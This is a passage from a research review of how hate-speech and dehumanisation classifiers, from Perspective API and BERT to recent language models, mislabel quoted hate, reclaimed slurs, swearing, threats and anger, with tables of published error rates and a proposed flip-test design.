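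Quoted hate was still harder for MiniMax than other non-hateful text. Its balanced accuracy of 95.3% means that it mislabelled at most about 9.5% of all the non-hateful texts. It also reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors on HateCheck, so a platform that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss most of these errors.

However, all four models in that audit gave the wrong label to only 26 of the 3,728 texts, and 24 of those abuse individuals or targets outside the protected groups. At most two can be denouncements, so at least 25 of the 27 denouncements that MiniMax got wrong were labelled correctly by at least one other model. Current models can therefore handle these sentences, though not all do so reliably.

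These results may overstate the improvement, because the models may have seen HateCheck's public texts in training. All four models also came from Chinese providers, so the results don't show how the leading American models would do.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested American models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models separate rules for how a text looks and for what its writer intends. The rule on appearance exempted toxic words that were mild, joking or quoted, unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. On both datasets with a breakdown of errors, every model still produced many more false alarms than misses under this rule. On one of them, a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 matched only 63% of the labels.

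This is weaker evidence about quotation than it seems, because the labels came from GPT-4.1's scores for each text, and the appearance label depended only on how offensive the wording was. The score for whether the writer was quoting or criticising counted only towards the intent label. In a sample of 200 texts, the majority view of five human annotators matched 82% of the appearance labels, so some of the apparent false alarms are probably labelling errors.

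The rule on intent, which exempted quotation, criticism and reporting, produced the opposite problem. Under it, GPT-5.2 found only 33% of the harmful texts among the same comments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to judge intent when the wording doesn't reveal it. A platform that tells a model to judge only intent may therefore protect counter-speech but miss more abuse.

Some models now make this error much less often on short English denouncements. Small open models still make it, as does MiniMax at a lower rate. Longer posts are less well tested, particularly those in which the objection is subtle or comes well after the quotation. Gligorić and colleagues found fewer errors in their misinformation test when the writer rejected a claim in strong terms, such as "lies" or "fake". HateCheck's denouncements are similarly blunt, so they may be easier to classify than many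 real replies. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) offers counter-speech tests in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and several other Southeast Asian languages.

These studies measure how often classifiers mislabel text that rejects hate. None of them added a quotation to a text that the classifier had already labelled correctly and compared the result with a control, so it is still unknown how often such an addition changes the label.

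### What the closure of Perspective API means for older results

Perspective's results on quoted hate describe the model as it was in December 2020. They cannot be rerun after December 31, 2026, when the service ends, and an exact repeat was already doubtful. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users choose an earlier version. They cite a 2023 study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which nearly halved the number of toxic prompts.

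To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can apply new thresholds to these scores or compare them with a new classifier's scores on the same texts, but they can't use the archive to score other texts. To run a new flip test on Perspective, they need to score the original, the edited text and the control before it shuts down.

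Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it may never have processed a condemnation that followed a long hateful quotation. This limit can't explain the HateCheck results, because HateCheck's texts average 48 characters.

The BERT results are easier to check because researchers can train BERT again on the same two collections of tweets, although a different random seed may change the outcome. HateCheck's texts also remain available, so researchers can still test future classifiers on the 173 denouncements, most of which Perspective misclassified.

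### The case for flagging quoted hate anyway

Some moderators might prefer a classifier that flags quoted hate, because a user can spread a hateful slogan while appearing to oppose it, by repeating it in full and adding a token objection. Gligorić and colleagues accept that mentioning harmful language can hide a speaker's real intention, and that people sometimes use counter-speech to harass political opponents. They warn that protecting counter-speech might let harmful content spread disguised as counter-speech.

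A quoted slur can also hurt readers from the targeted group, even when the writer condemns it. People disagree about whether writers should mention certain slurs at all, especially when an inoffensive alternative exists. MiniMax's complaint about a repeated phrase reflects a similar view.

Some people may object to a hateful slogan as a pretext for spreading it, which is a good reason to check whether an objection is sincere. A classifier that flags most sincere denouncements doesn't make that check, since it gives the same label to people who spread the slogan and people who oppose it. The concern about pretexts is strongest for quotations with no clear condemnation, which a well-built test leaves out.

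Platforms need a different rule to address the harm to readers. *Lost in Moderation* notes that besides deleting a post, platforms can add a warning, restrict it by age or stop recommending it. A platform could therefore hide a quoted slur behind a warning without treating the writer as hateful. If it wants to restrict every appearance of certain words, it should call the label "contains a slur" and test the classifier against that definition. A researcher who counts denouncements as hate would also overestimate how much hate a community produces, especially where people often denounce it.

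False alarms also affect people whom platforms say they want to protect. When Gligorić and colleagues wrote in 2024, TikTok's rules exempted counter-speech that doesn't harass anyone, and Facebook advised publishers on how to word counter-speech so that its systems wouldn't mistake it for hate. Under such rules, removing a sincere denouncement is a mistake. It can also leave the original remark up without a reply, if that remark was subtle enough to escape the classifier.

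## Results when slurs, swearing, threats or anger attack no protected group

Many harmless texts contain hostile words that the writer neither quotes nor rejects. People use slurs for themselves, swear at the weather, threaten their brothers and get angry about injustice. HateCheck tests most of these cases separately. The table gives the share of texts that BERT-D, BERT-F and Perspective's "identity attack" score labelled correctly in Röttger and colleagues' original tests. Every text has the gold label "not hateful".

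| Functional test | Example | Texts | BERT-D | BERT-F | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | "I'm the freshest [SLUR] in the room." | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% |
| Homonym of a slur | "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." | 30 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| Swearing | "I wish someone could get me the f*** out of here." | 100 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Abuse of an object | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | 65 | 87.7% | 84.6% | 95.4% |
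| Abuse of an individual | "You make me sick." | 65 | 27.7% | 55.4% | 84.6% |
| Abuse of an unprotected group | "Death to all capitalists." | 62 | 35.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% |

### Slurs

An experimenter could test a reclaimed slur by changing "I'm hosting the street party this year" to "I'm hosting the street party this year, like the proud [SLUR] I am". The older classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. BERT-D labelled 60.4% of hateful texts such as "You are just a [SLUR] to me" as hateful, and 60.5% of the reclaimed uses. The rates were 41.0% and 66.7% for BERT-F, and 66.0% and 71.6% for Perspective. The comparison is rough because the reclaimed texts cover only five slurs, but it provides no evidence that these classifiers could tell the two uses apart.

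Their verdicts depended heavily on the word itself:

| Reclaimed word | Texts | BERT-D | BERT-F | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur reclaimed by Black speakers | 19 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Two slurs reclaimed by gay speakers | 32 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| "Queer" | 15 | 0.0% | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Sexist insult reclaimed by women | 15 | 100.0% | 93.3% | 73.3% |

BERT-D classified nearly all reclaimed uses of the racist slur as non-hateful, along with all those of the sexist slur, but none of those of the other three slurs. Its overall score of 39.5% doesn't describe how it treats any single slur. An experimenter who tests only one slur could conclude that BERT-D handles reclamation almost perfectly or not at all, depending on the slur.

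Homonyms of slurs caused fewer errors. The matching edit replaces "odd" with "queer" in "I had this odd feeling", and the three classifiers flagged 30% to 37% of such texts. The test has only 30 texts, so each accounts for 3.3 percentage points and the differences between the classifiers mean little.

Newer models still have trouble with reclaimed slurs. In Wang and Song's audit, GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful texts about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on texts about Black people contained a reclaimed slur. HateCheck has only 19 texts with that slur, and GLM flagged 42% of them, about nine times its rate on the other non-hateful texts about Black people (about 5%). This is still a clear improvement on Perspective, which flagged all 19.

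### Whether purpose or policy decides the verdict on a reclaimed slur

HateCheck's reclaimed slurs appear in short sentences written for the test. Chance and Chang used 300 posts, about half of them from Twitter and most of the rest from the dataset by Vidgen and colleagues. Each post contains one of three slurs (one racist, one homophobic and one sexist). At least five annotators from the relevant community judged each post, and in about 59% of cases the majority considered the slur reclaimed.

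The audit compared four moderation systems with general-purpose models from the same families, and used Perspective as a baseline. Being built for moderation made no consistent difference to performance. On F1 for reclaimed posts, ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, while GPT-4o was slightly ahead of OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. Llama Guard 3 beat Llama 3.1 by only 0.01.

WildGuard, a system for moderating conversations with chatbots, did worst. It flagged every reclaimed post, and its overall accuracy was 37%. Labeling every slur as reclaimed would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation exceeded that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

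A system's policy wording didn't reliably determine its verdict either. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that a reclaimed slur does neither, yet Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the racist and homophobic slurs at high rates. ShieldGemma's policy, by contrast, names racial slurs as a violation, so it may be following its instructions when it flags a reclaimed one.

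Whether the researchers could change the verdict depended most on a written policy. Their first prompt asked only whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The second defined both terms and told the model to assume the author belonged to the community. For ShieldGemma, they instead added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat, the general-purpose relative of WildGuard. The researchers could not steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard this way.

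A higher F1 did not necessarily mean that a model distinguished reclaimed from derogatory posts better. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest overall gain in the audit, but the added statement lowered its average violation score for both kinds of post, by 0.06 for derogatory posts and 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the racist slur, the two reductions were nearly equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. The statement therefore worked much like a higher threshold for flagging posts. It cleared many reclaimed posts because ShieldGemma had been flagging too many, but it also made real abuse easier to miss.

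The audit probably overstates how often the systems misread a post. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, but the first prompt didn't mention this, and systems such as Perspective couldn't take it into account. A post that is friendly from a member of the group can be abusive from someone outside it, so some disagreements may reflect missing information. Chance and Chang also didn't test the same posts without the slur, so their results measure agreement with annotators, not a flip rate.

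### Swearing

The simplest test of swearing adds a swear word to a harmless sentence, changing "My keys are in the other coat" to "My f***ing keys are in the other coat". The older classifiers rarely flagged such texts as hateful. Out of 100, BERT-D flagged one, BERT-F none and Perspective two. When the swearing was aimed at a protected group, Perspective flagged every text, BERT-D flagged 82.9% and BERT-F flagged 72.9%.

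The training data may explain why the BERT models did so well. Both tweet datasets have a separate label for posts that are offensive or abusive but not hateful, and Röttger and colleagues merged them into the "not hateful" class. The models therefore probably learned from many non-hateful examples that contained swear words.

In *Profanity as a cue* (March 2026), Ye, Song and colleagues added a general swear word to the end of HateCheck texts that contained no swearing, either as its own sentence, in brackets or after a comma. They tested Perspective, Llama Guard 3 and four open language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

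Adding a swear word greatly reduced accuracy on non-hateful texts. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy than smaller ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss in the larger models but often increased it in the smaller ones. Llama Guard 3 remained the most accurate. On hateful texts, the swear word had little effect on the language models.

These results seem to contradict HateCheck's, but the texts differ. HateCheck's examples of harmless swearing are about lost keys and bad days, while most of the non-hateful texts that Ye and colleagues edited name a protected group. Their edit turns "I live with two [GROUP]" into "I live with two [GROUP]. F***.", which a reader could easily take as a complaint about the housemates. They chose untargeted swear words to avoid changing the label, but they don't report having people relabel the edited texts, so some of the apparent errors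 may be correct answers. The experiment also had no harmless addition as a control, so it can't separate the effect of swearing from that of an odd final word.

Ye and colleagues also tested unedited posts from REACT, a multilingual collection in which people labelled hate and swearing separately. They gave the language models no examples and did not ask them to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy on non-hateful posts, averaged over five target groups.

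| Classifier | Without swearing | With swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97% | 83% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 97% | 77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97% | 77% |

All six systems did worse on posts with swearing, by between 5 and 20 points. But agreement between pairs of human annotators also fell, from 96% to 86%, so these posts are probably harder to label correctly. Perspective's high scores don't show that it detects hate well, because it missed 87% of the hateful posts without swearing. Llama Guard 3 had been the steadiest system when the researchers added swear words to HateCheck, but here it tied for last place.

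Evidence from other languages is limited. On harmless swearing in Vietnamese, nine fine-tuned models in *SEAHateCheck* scored between 25% and 63%. All the scores are multiples of one eighth, which suggests the test had only eight texts.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which language models wrongly refused to rewrite hateful posts in cleaner language. Swear words appeared in about 60% of the refused posts from one dataset, 50% from another and 20% from a third. The study concludes that a post's meaning affects refusals more than its swear words do. This is plausible, but the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often swear words appeared in the posts that models agreed to rewrite.

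### Threats and abuse aimed at other targets

Adding "and I'll kill him if he scratches it" to "My brother borrowed my bike" introduces a threat without attacking a protected group. HateCheck has no separate test for such threats. Its three tests of abuse not aimed at protected groups mix threats, such as "I will hurt you", with insults.

The older classifiers made the fewest errors on abuse of objects, wrongly flagging between 5% and 15% of it. This is good evidence that they didn't react to hostile adjectives alone. Perspective flagged 4.6% of texts about objects, such as "All cocktails like these are vile", but 95.7% of texts that describe protected groups in similar terms, such as "All [GROUP] like them are vile".

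The models differed much more on abuse of individuals. BERT-D flagged 72.3% of it, BERT-F 44.6% and Perspective 15.4%. The gap between the two BERT models probably comes mostly from the different tweets they were trained on, although Calabrese and colleagues found with RoBERTa that the random seed can also change results on this test considerably.

Perspective's low false-alarm rate depends on which of its scores the tester uses. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) compared its "toxicity" and "identity attack" scores on the GPT-HateCheck texts. The two scores disagreed most on abuse of individuals, harmless swearing and reclaimed slurs, which tended to receive a high toxicity score but a low identity-attack score. A tester who treats toxicity as hate would therefore find many more false alarms.

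Perspective flagged 37.1% of abuse aimed at unprotected groups, such as artists or capitalists, and 15.4% of abuse aimed at individuals. This is probably because sentences like "Death to all capitalists" have the same form as hate against a protected group. To classify them correctly, a classifier must have learned which groups the definition of hate protects, and general knowledge of language doesn't include that.

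Whether abuse of individuals counts as hateful is open to dispute. HateCheck labels "You make me sick" as non-hateful, but the same words could be hateful in a reply to a user from a protected group. Many people also use "hate speech" for any vicious personal attack.

Some language models seem to use this broader meaning by default. Melis and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a definition that covers any malevolent content towards a group or an individual, whatever the motive. Its macro-F1 on HateCheck was 78.6, the same as with no definition, but 75.1 with HateCheck's own definition. The researchers infer that Mistral's default concept of hate is close to offensive language in general. When they told it that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, its error rate on harmless texts that resemble hate fell from 34.8% to 23.3%, but it missed more hate written with altered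 spelling.

Newer models also flag texts that HateCheck labels non-hateful. In Wang and Song's audit, all four models flagged the same 24 texts about individuals and other unprotected targets, including "You are human garbage". HateCheck has 192 such texts, counting those about objects, so each model gets at least one in eight wrong by HateCheck's standard.

But a broader definition can't explain all of their answers. GLM labelled "She should be killed" hateful, although HateCheck treats it as abuse of an individual. It labelled "I really am just going to murder that woman" non-hateful on the grounds that the target was an individual, although HateCheck counts it as hate. People can reasonably disagree with HateCheck about either sentence, but it is hard to think of a definition that would justify both of GLM's answers.

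An experimenter who wants an undisputed label should therefore aim the threat at an object, such as an alarm clock. A threat against a person is still useful if the classifier's instructions clearly exclude personal abuse from the definition of hate.

### Anger and other negative emotions

People often respond to hate with anger. A tester can imitate this by adding "and it makes me furious" to "Somebody wrote an insult about [GROUP] on the bus shelter". The addition makes the text angrier but also makes it clearer that the writer opposes the insult, so a good classifier should be less likely to flag it.

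Jin and colleagues examined how the emotion in a text relates to the accuracy of five detectors: HateBERT, Perspective's "identity attack" score, two sizes of Llama Guard 3, and ToxDect, a RoBERTa model whose developers had tried to reduce its bias. They had GPT-4o identify the emotions in GPT-HateCheck's texts and grouped them as positive, negative or ambiguous. The table shows how often each detector correctly labelled non-hateful texts.

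| Detector | Positive emotion (811 texts) | Negative emotion (523 texts) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 91% | 32% | 59 |
| ToxDect | 85% | 48% | 37 |
| Perspective API | 95% | 83% | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 94% | 85% | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 98% | 94% | 4 |

HateBERT flagged 68% of the harmless texts with negative emotions, while the larger Llama Guard flagged only 6%. Jin and colleagues conclude that detectors confuse hatefulness with negative emotion, and warn that the detectors may silence people who express anger or sadness about hate.

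The numbers fit that explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of emotion. In this dataset, many of the harmless texts with positive emotions praise a group, while those with negative emotions include insults that tell somebody to kill themselves and counter-speech that quotes hate. These texts differ in wording as well as emotion, so a detector that reacted only to violent words could produce the same pattern.

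Some of the gold labels are also doubtful. One text labelled non-hateful calls for the eradication of all heterosexuals, although HateCheck's definition protects sexual orientation. A detector that follows the definition and flags this text is counted as wrong. The differences are therefore probably larger than the effect of anger alone. A better test would add a calm reaction and a furious one to the same text and compare the predictions.

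The study also measured the effect of naming a group by filling 333 HateCheck templates with seven different groups. ToxDect scored the versions about Black people an average of 33.9 points above the middle score for the same template, despite its developers' efforts to reduce bias. All five detectors gave higher scores to texts about Black people, gay people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people. The detectors were also more accurate on texts that expressed strong stereotypes, whether hostile or favourable, than on texts that expressed mild ones.

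The four models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 can't be nearly as sensitive to a negative tone as HateBERT was. HateCheck contains 506 non-hateful texts that either denounce hate or attack an unprotected target, and nearly all are negative in tone. Even if every false alarm by MiniMax, the least accurate of the four, were on these texts, it would have flagged at most about 22% of them.

### Which elements affect predictions most

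HateCheck gives the most comparable figures because the same three classifiers, BERT-D, BERT-F and Perspective, labelled all its texts. The table ranks the elements by the average share of harmless texts that these classifiers flagged. The newer results come from different models and sometimes different texts, so they can't be ranked in the same way.

| Element | Flagged by the older classifiers, on average | Newer results |
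|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | 66% | GLM flagged 42% of texts with the slur reclaimed by Black speakers |
| Abuse of an unprotected group | 47% | Four models each flagged at least 12.5% of all abuse of unprotected targets |
| Abuse of an individual | 44% | Included in the figure above |
| Homonym of a slur | 33% | No comparable rate |
| Abuse of an object | 11% | Included in the figure for unprotected groups |
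| Swearing | 1% | Six classifiers flagged 5% to 23% of harmless REACT posts with swearing |

Negated and quoted hate caused more errors than anything in the table, at 90% and 75%. HateCheck has no separate test for anger, but GPT-HateCheck includes harmless texts with negative emotions, and Perspective flagged 17% of them. For Perspective, anger would therefore rank below slur homonyms and above abuse aimed at objects. It would rank much higher for HateBERT.

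Only the top and bottom of the ranking are reasonably certain. Reclaimed slurs caused many errors in all three older classifiers, and swearing caused almost none. The order in between depends on the classifier. Abuse of individuals caused more errors than reclaimed slurs for BERT-D, but fewer than homonyms for Perspective. A slur also names a group, which the other elements need not do, so part of its effect may come from the group rather than the insult.

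These error rates come from different texts for each element. Adding each element to the same harmless texts, with a matched control, could produce a different ranking. Swearing is the most likely to move up, because the drops that Ye and colleagues found came from adding it to texts that mostly name a group.

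## Results for classifiers of dehumanisation

A classifier of dehumanisation should detect whether a text describes or treats people as less than human. Most dehumanising posts are also hostile, so a classifier that reacts only to hostility can label many of them correctly. Baes, Raszewski and colleagues, in *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse*, describe dehumanisation as distinct from hatred or dislike, though a negative view of the group usually accompanies it. To test whether a classifier relies on hostility, an experimenter can add hostility to texts without changing whether they dehumanise anyone, then count how often the classifier's label changes.

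No published study appears to have tested dehumanisation classifiers by adding hateful or negative elements to text. The closest is *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), which tests misogyny detectors on text that mixes Hindi and English. It pairs sentences that use a slur with sentences that condemn it, and masks the slur in both, so a model can only tell them apart by the words of negation and condemnation. On 144 such sentences, the best of several simple word-based models failed on roughly one pair in five. Because these edits change the correct label, they can show whether a model detects condemnation, but not whether added hostility causes errors.

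The evidence on dehumanisation is therefore indirect, and comes from how classifiers label existing posts that are hostile, dehumanising or both.

### How to run the injection test

The test needs some texts that dehumanise a group and some that don't, such as these:

> The [GROUP] on our street are rats.

> The [GROUP] on our street hold a market every Sunday.

The experimenter adds one hostile element at a time: a threat ("Somebody should hurt them"), a slur that doesn't refer to an animal or object ("Typical [SLUR]"), or a negative stance ("I can't stand them"). Each has a harmless control of the same length ("Somebody should phone them", "Typical neighbours" and "I often see them"). None of the six additions should change whether the text dehumanises anyone.

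| Starting text | Addition | Expected label | What a flip suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Threat | Not dehumanising | The classifier treats violence as denial of humanity |
| Market | Slur | Not dehumanising | It treats any insult to a group as dehumanising |
| Market | Negative stance | Not dehumanising | It treats dislike as dehumanising |
| Market | Control | Not dehumanising | It is unstable, or reacts to length or odd wording |
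| Rats | Threat | Dehumanising | The threat distracts it from the comparison with rats |
| Rats | Slur | Dehumanising | It now treats the text as an ordinary insult |
| Rats | Negative stance | Dehumanising | It now treats the text as ordinary dislike |
| Rats | Control | Dehumanising | It is unstable, or reacts to length or odd wording |

The expected labels match the instructions that Assenmacher and colleagues gave their annotators. One example in those instructions is a statement of hatred for women that includes a swear word and a sexist insult. Annotators were supposed to mark it as offensive but not to highlight any implicit dehumanisation, because it doesn't describe women as irrational, cold or otherwise lacking a human trait.

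Under Engelmann and colleagues' broader definition, adding the negative stance would change the text's label. Annotators also need to check whether adding the slur changes the label, since many slurs imply that a group is inferior.

If a classifier detects only hostility, adding hostility should often flip its label for the market sentence but rarely for the rats sentence, which it already labels "dehumanising". A low flip rate on openly dehumanising texts is therefore no evidence that a classifier detects dehumanisation rather than just hostility.

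Mild dehumanisation is more informative. Suppose a classifier labels "[GROUP] are childish in their decisions" as "not dehumanising", but switches to "dehumanising" when the experimenter adds "Somebody should hurt them". The new label is correct under Assenmacher's definition, but the classifier switched because of the threat. A flip rate calculated only on texts that the classifier first labelled correctly leaves out such cases, so the experimenter should report them separately.

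### Early detectors built on negative words

Some early detectors included hostility in their definition of dehumanisation. The baseline that Engelmann and colleagues built in 2024 combined a keyword list with a paragraph's average valence, which measures how pleasant or unpleasant its words are. Adding a threat lowers the average valence, so by design it would push this baseline towards labelling the paragraph as dehumanising.

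Engelmann and colleagues also ran the baseline on 565,304 paragraphs from film subtitles and web forums. It flagged 10.6% of them, or about 60,000. A version of HateBERT trained on their labelled texts flagged 8.03%. The paragraphs have no gold labels, so the difference doesn't show which method was more accurate.

Saffari and colleagues tested similar word-based signals on 906 dehumanising posts and 906 posts with other kinds of hate. One signal required both unpleasant words and a verb that portrays the group negatively. Its reported scores imply that it flagged only 26 of the dehumanising posts and 29 of the others. Another signal measured how close a text's words were in meaning to words such as "vermin" and "cockroach". It flagged 475 of the dehumanising posts and 383 of the others, only slightly better than guessing.

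### Telling dehumanisation from other hate

The same 1,812 posts provide the best available evidence on language models. All of them are hateful, so a model can't separate the two halves by detecting hate. In 2025, Saffari and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

With the simplest prompt, each model had to identify the groups mentioned in a post and decide whether the author dehumanised them, without a definition or examples. Claude was right on 54.19% of the posts, compared with 50% for guessing. With five examples of dehumanisation in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 78.42%.

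The F1 scores reveal what went wrong without examples. Claude's F1 was 67.83 on the dehumanising posts but only 20.50 on the other hateful posts. An accuracy of 54.19% means that it got 982 of the 1,812 posts right and 830 wrong. With two labels, the F1 score for either class is

F1 = 2c / (2c + 830)

where c is the number of posts in that class that the model labelled correctly. Setting F1 to 0.205 gives c = 107. Claude therefore correctly labelled only 107 of the 906 other hateful posts as "not dehumanising" and wrongly flagged the remaining 799. It found 875 of the 906 dehumanising posts, but mostly because it flagged nearly everything.

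The same calculation gives the counts for other settings. When the prompt included examples, the models could answer "blatant", "subtle" or "none", and Saffari and colleagues counted the answers in two ways.

| Model and setting | Dehumanising posts flagged | Other hateful posts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no examples | 875 (97%) | 799 (88%) | 54.19% |
| Claude, five examples, only "blatant" counts | 833 (92%) | 318 (35%) | 78.42% |
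| Claude, five examples, "blatant" and "subtle" count | 890 (98%) | 820 (91%) | 53.86% |
| Qwen, five examples, only "blatant" counts | 616 (68%) | 282 (31%) | 68.43% |
| Mistral, no examples | 809 (89%) | 667 (74%) | 57.84% |
| GPT, no examples | 737 (81%) | 746 (82%) | 49.50% |

Much of Claude's improvement came from applying a stricter threshold to the same kind of judgement, so the examples alone don't explain it. When "subtle" counted as dehumanising, Claude did no better with five examples than with none, and it flagged 820 of the other hateful posts. It improved only when the researchers stopped counting "subtle", which removed 502 false alarms and lost only 57 correct answers. Saffari and colleagues didn't offer Claude the three possible answers without also giving it examples, so we can't tell from their results how much the examples contributed.

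The choice of examples affected Claude's results. With a different set of five, its accuracy was 71.47%, and it called 472 of the other hateful posts blatantly dehumanising, up from 318 with the first set. The first set consists mostly of comparisons with insects, monkeys and other animals. The second includes a post that calls immigrants "invaders" without comparing them to anything non-human, which may have led Claude to apply the label more broadly.

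Of the 20 combinations of model, prompt and counting rule, 16 had an accuracy between 48.8% and 58.1%. The other four were those in which Claude and Qwen were given examples and only "blatant" counted. Claude's accuracy fell slightly, to 76.88%, when it was asked to explain its answers.

Claude also flagged posts that weren't hateful. In another test, Saffari and colleagues replaced the 906 other hateful posts with a random mixture of 414 hateful and 492 non-hateful ones. Without examples, Claude flagged 533 of them. At most 414 of those were hateful, so it flagged at least 119 (24%) of the non-hateful posts. The non-hateful posts in this dataset often contain hostile words, because annotators wrote many of them to fool a classifier.

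These models are old, and their successors may do much better. But the results show that a model can have good recall for dehumanisation and still fail to separate it from hate. Claude would have seemed almost perfect if it had been tested only on the 906 dehumanising posts.

### Which kinds of hate the models confuse

The types of hate that the models wrongly flagged give some idea of what they reacted to. The table shows results for Claude when given five examples and for Mistral when given none.

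| Type of hate | Posts | Wrongly flagged by Claude | Wrongly flagged by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | 652 | 283 (43%) | 523 (80%) |
| Animosity | 209 | 18 (9%) | 108 (52%) |
| Threatening language | 36 | 17 (47%) | 33 (92%) |
| Support for hateful entities | 9 | 0 (0%) | 3 (33%) |

Both models flagged threats and open attacks far more often than the subtler abuse labelled as animosity. A classifier that reacts to open hostility would produce this pattern. For example, Claude called a threat to beat up the next member of a group the writer met blatantly dehumanising, although the post didn't deny that its target was human.

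The comparison between the models is less informative, because Claude had examples and a stricter counting rule. Without them, Claude wrongly flagged 799 posts, more than Mistral's 667.

There were also only 36 threats. Claude got 17 of them wrong, so its true error rate on such posts could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 63%. Some of these errors are also doubtful, especially for derogation, because each post has only one type label. A post that calls a group stupid is derogation in this dataset, but Assenmacher and colleagues would call it implicitly dehumanising. Some of Claude's 502 "subtle" answers may be correct under their definition.

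Claude did better on threats when it could label them as threats. In a separate experiment, Saffari and colleagues asked Claude and GPT to choose among the five types of hate and "not hate". Claude separated threats from the other types fairly well, although its overall accuracy was only 64.84%. GPT's was 55.52%, and it labelled about a third of the dehumanising posts as derogation. A model that can answer only "dehumanising" or "not dehumanising" may label a post "dehumanising" just because it is vicious. An experimenter can check this by running the injection test with and without a separate question about threats.

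The models also missed dehumanisation that was phrased indirectly. One post, which contained no threat, slur or swear word, asked whether a dog or a member of a group was smarter and answered that the dog obviously was. The models did not detect the dehumanisation when the prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer or for one of three labels, but they did when it asked for an explanation.

### Differences between target groups

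Saffari and colleagues also compared errors across target groups. Mistral wrongly flagged posts about gay men, Chinese people and trans people most often, and missed more dehumanisation of refugees and South Asians. Claude performed more evenly, but missed relatively many posts that dehumanised lesbians or immigrants. For most groups, both models wrongly flagged posts more often than they missed dehumanisation.

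These differences are less certain than they seem. Each group's error figure is its number of errors divided by all the posts about that group, so it depends partly on how many of the posts were dehumanising. For example, if a model wrongly flags half of all posts without dehumanisation, a group with 15 non-dehumanising posts out of 20 has an error figure of 37.5%, while a group with 5 out of 20 has a figure of 12.5%, even though the model treats both groups alike.

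The significance test doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't compare the groups with each other. It only checks whether each error rate is above zero, which is true of nearly any imperfect model. Some groups also have very few posts. Gay men and Chinese people aren't among the 15 most frequent targets, so each has at most 29. An injection test could avoid these problems by inserting different group names into the same sentences and adding the same threat to each.

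### When annotators judge offensiveness separately

Assenmacher and colleagues asked annotators whether each post was offensive and whether any part of it was dehumanising. Annotators often answered yes to one question and no to the other.

The team selected 4,000 English posts as likely cases of explicit dehumanisation, such as comparisons with animals. Annotators found 2,202 of them offensive but only 1,591 explicitly dehumanising, so at least 611 were offensive without being explicitly dehumanising. In another 4,000 posts, selected as likely implicit cases, 2,362 were dehumanising and 2,009 offensive, so at least 353 were dehumanising even though most annotators did not find their wording or content offensive. A classifier that detected offensiveness perfectly would get all 964 of these posts wrong.

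Perspective API's toxicity score, HateBERT and the related model MetaHateBERT did reasonably well on animalistic dehumanisation with strongly negative wording, such as a post comparing a nationality to an unwanted, fast-spreading virus. As one would expect of toxicity classifiers, they tended to miss milder cases. One example is a joke that the writer's dogs must be Republicans, because when one barks for no reason, they all do. The joke implies that Republicans follow each other mindlessly, but none of its words are hostile.

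None of these three models had learned to detect dehumanisation, so their misses aren't a fault in themselves. But the misses show that a toxicity score is a poor substitute for a dehumanisation label, especially for finding mild cases.

Training on the new data improved the results. Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models reached an average F1 of 0.774 with 70 billion parameters and 0.76 with 8 billion, across explicit and implicit forms of animalistic and mechanistic dehumanisation. On the same average, HateBERT reached 0.74 after fine-tuning, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.73 with examples in the prompt.

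Assenmacher and colleagues then read the posts that most of the fine-tuned models had labelled in the same way. The models correctly labelled a sentence about the sexes of earthworms as not dehumanising, and the team infers that they don't rely only on trigger words such as animal names. The example does show that the models don't label every text containing an animal word as dehumanising. But they could still be relying on hostility, because the sentence isn't hostile and a hostility detector would accept it too.

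A more telling example is a post that calls a nationality "a filthy people". Annotators saw it as prejudice without a comparison to anything subhuman, but the models predicted explicit animalistic dehumanisation. The error could have come from the hostility of "filthy" or from its closeness to the language of disgust. An experimenter could separate these causes by replacing "filthy" with an equally hostile word, such as "hateful", and comparing the predictions.

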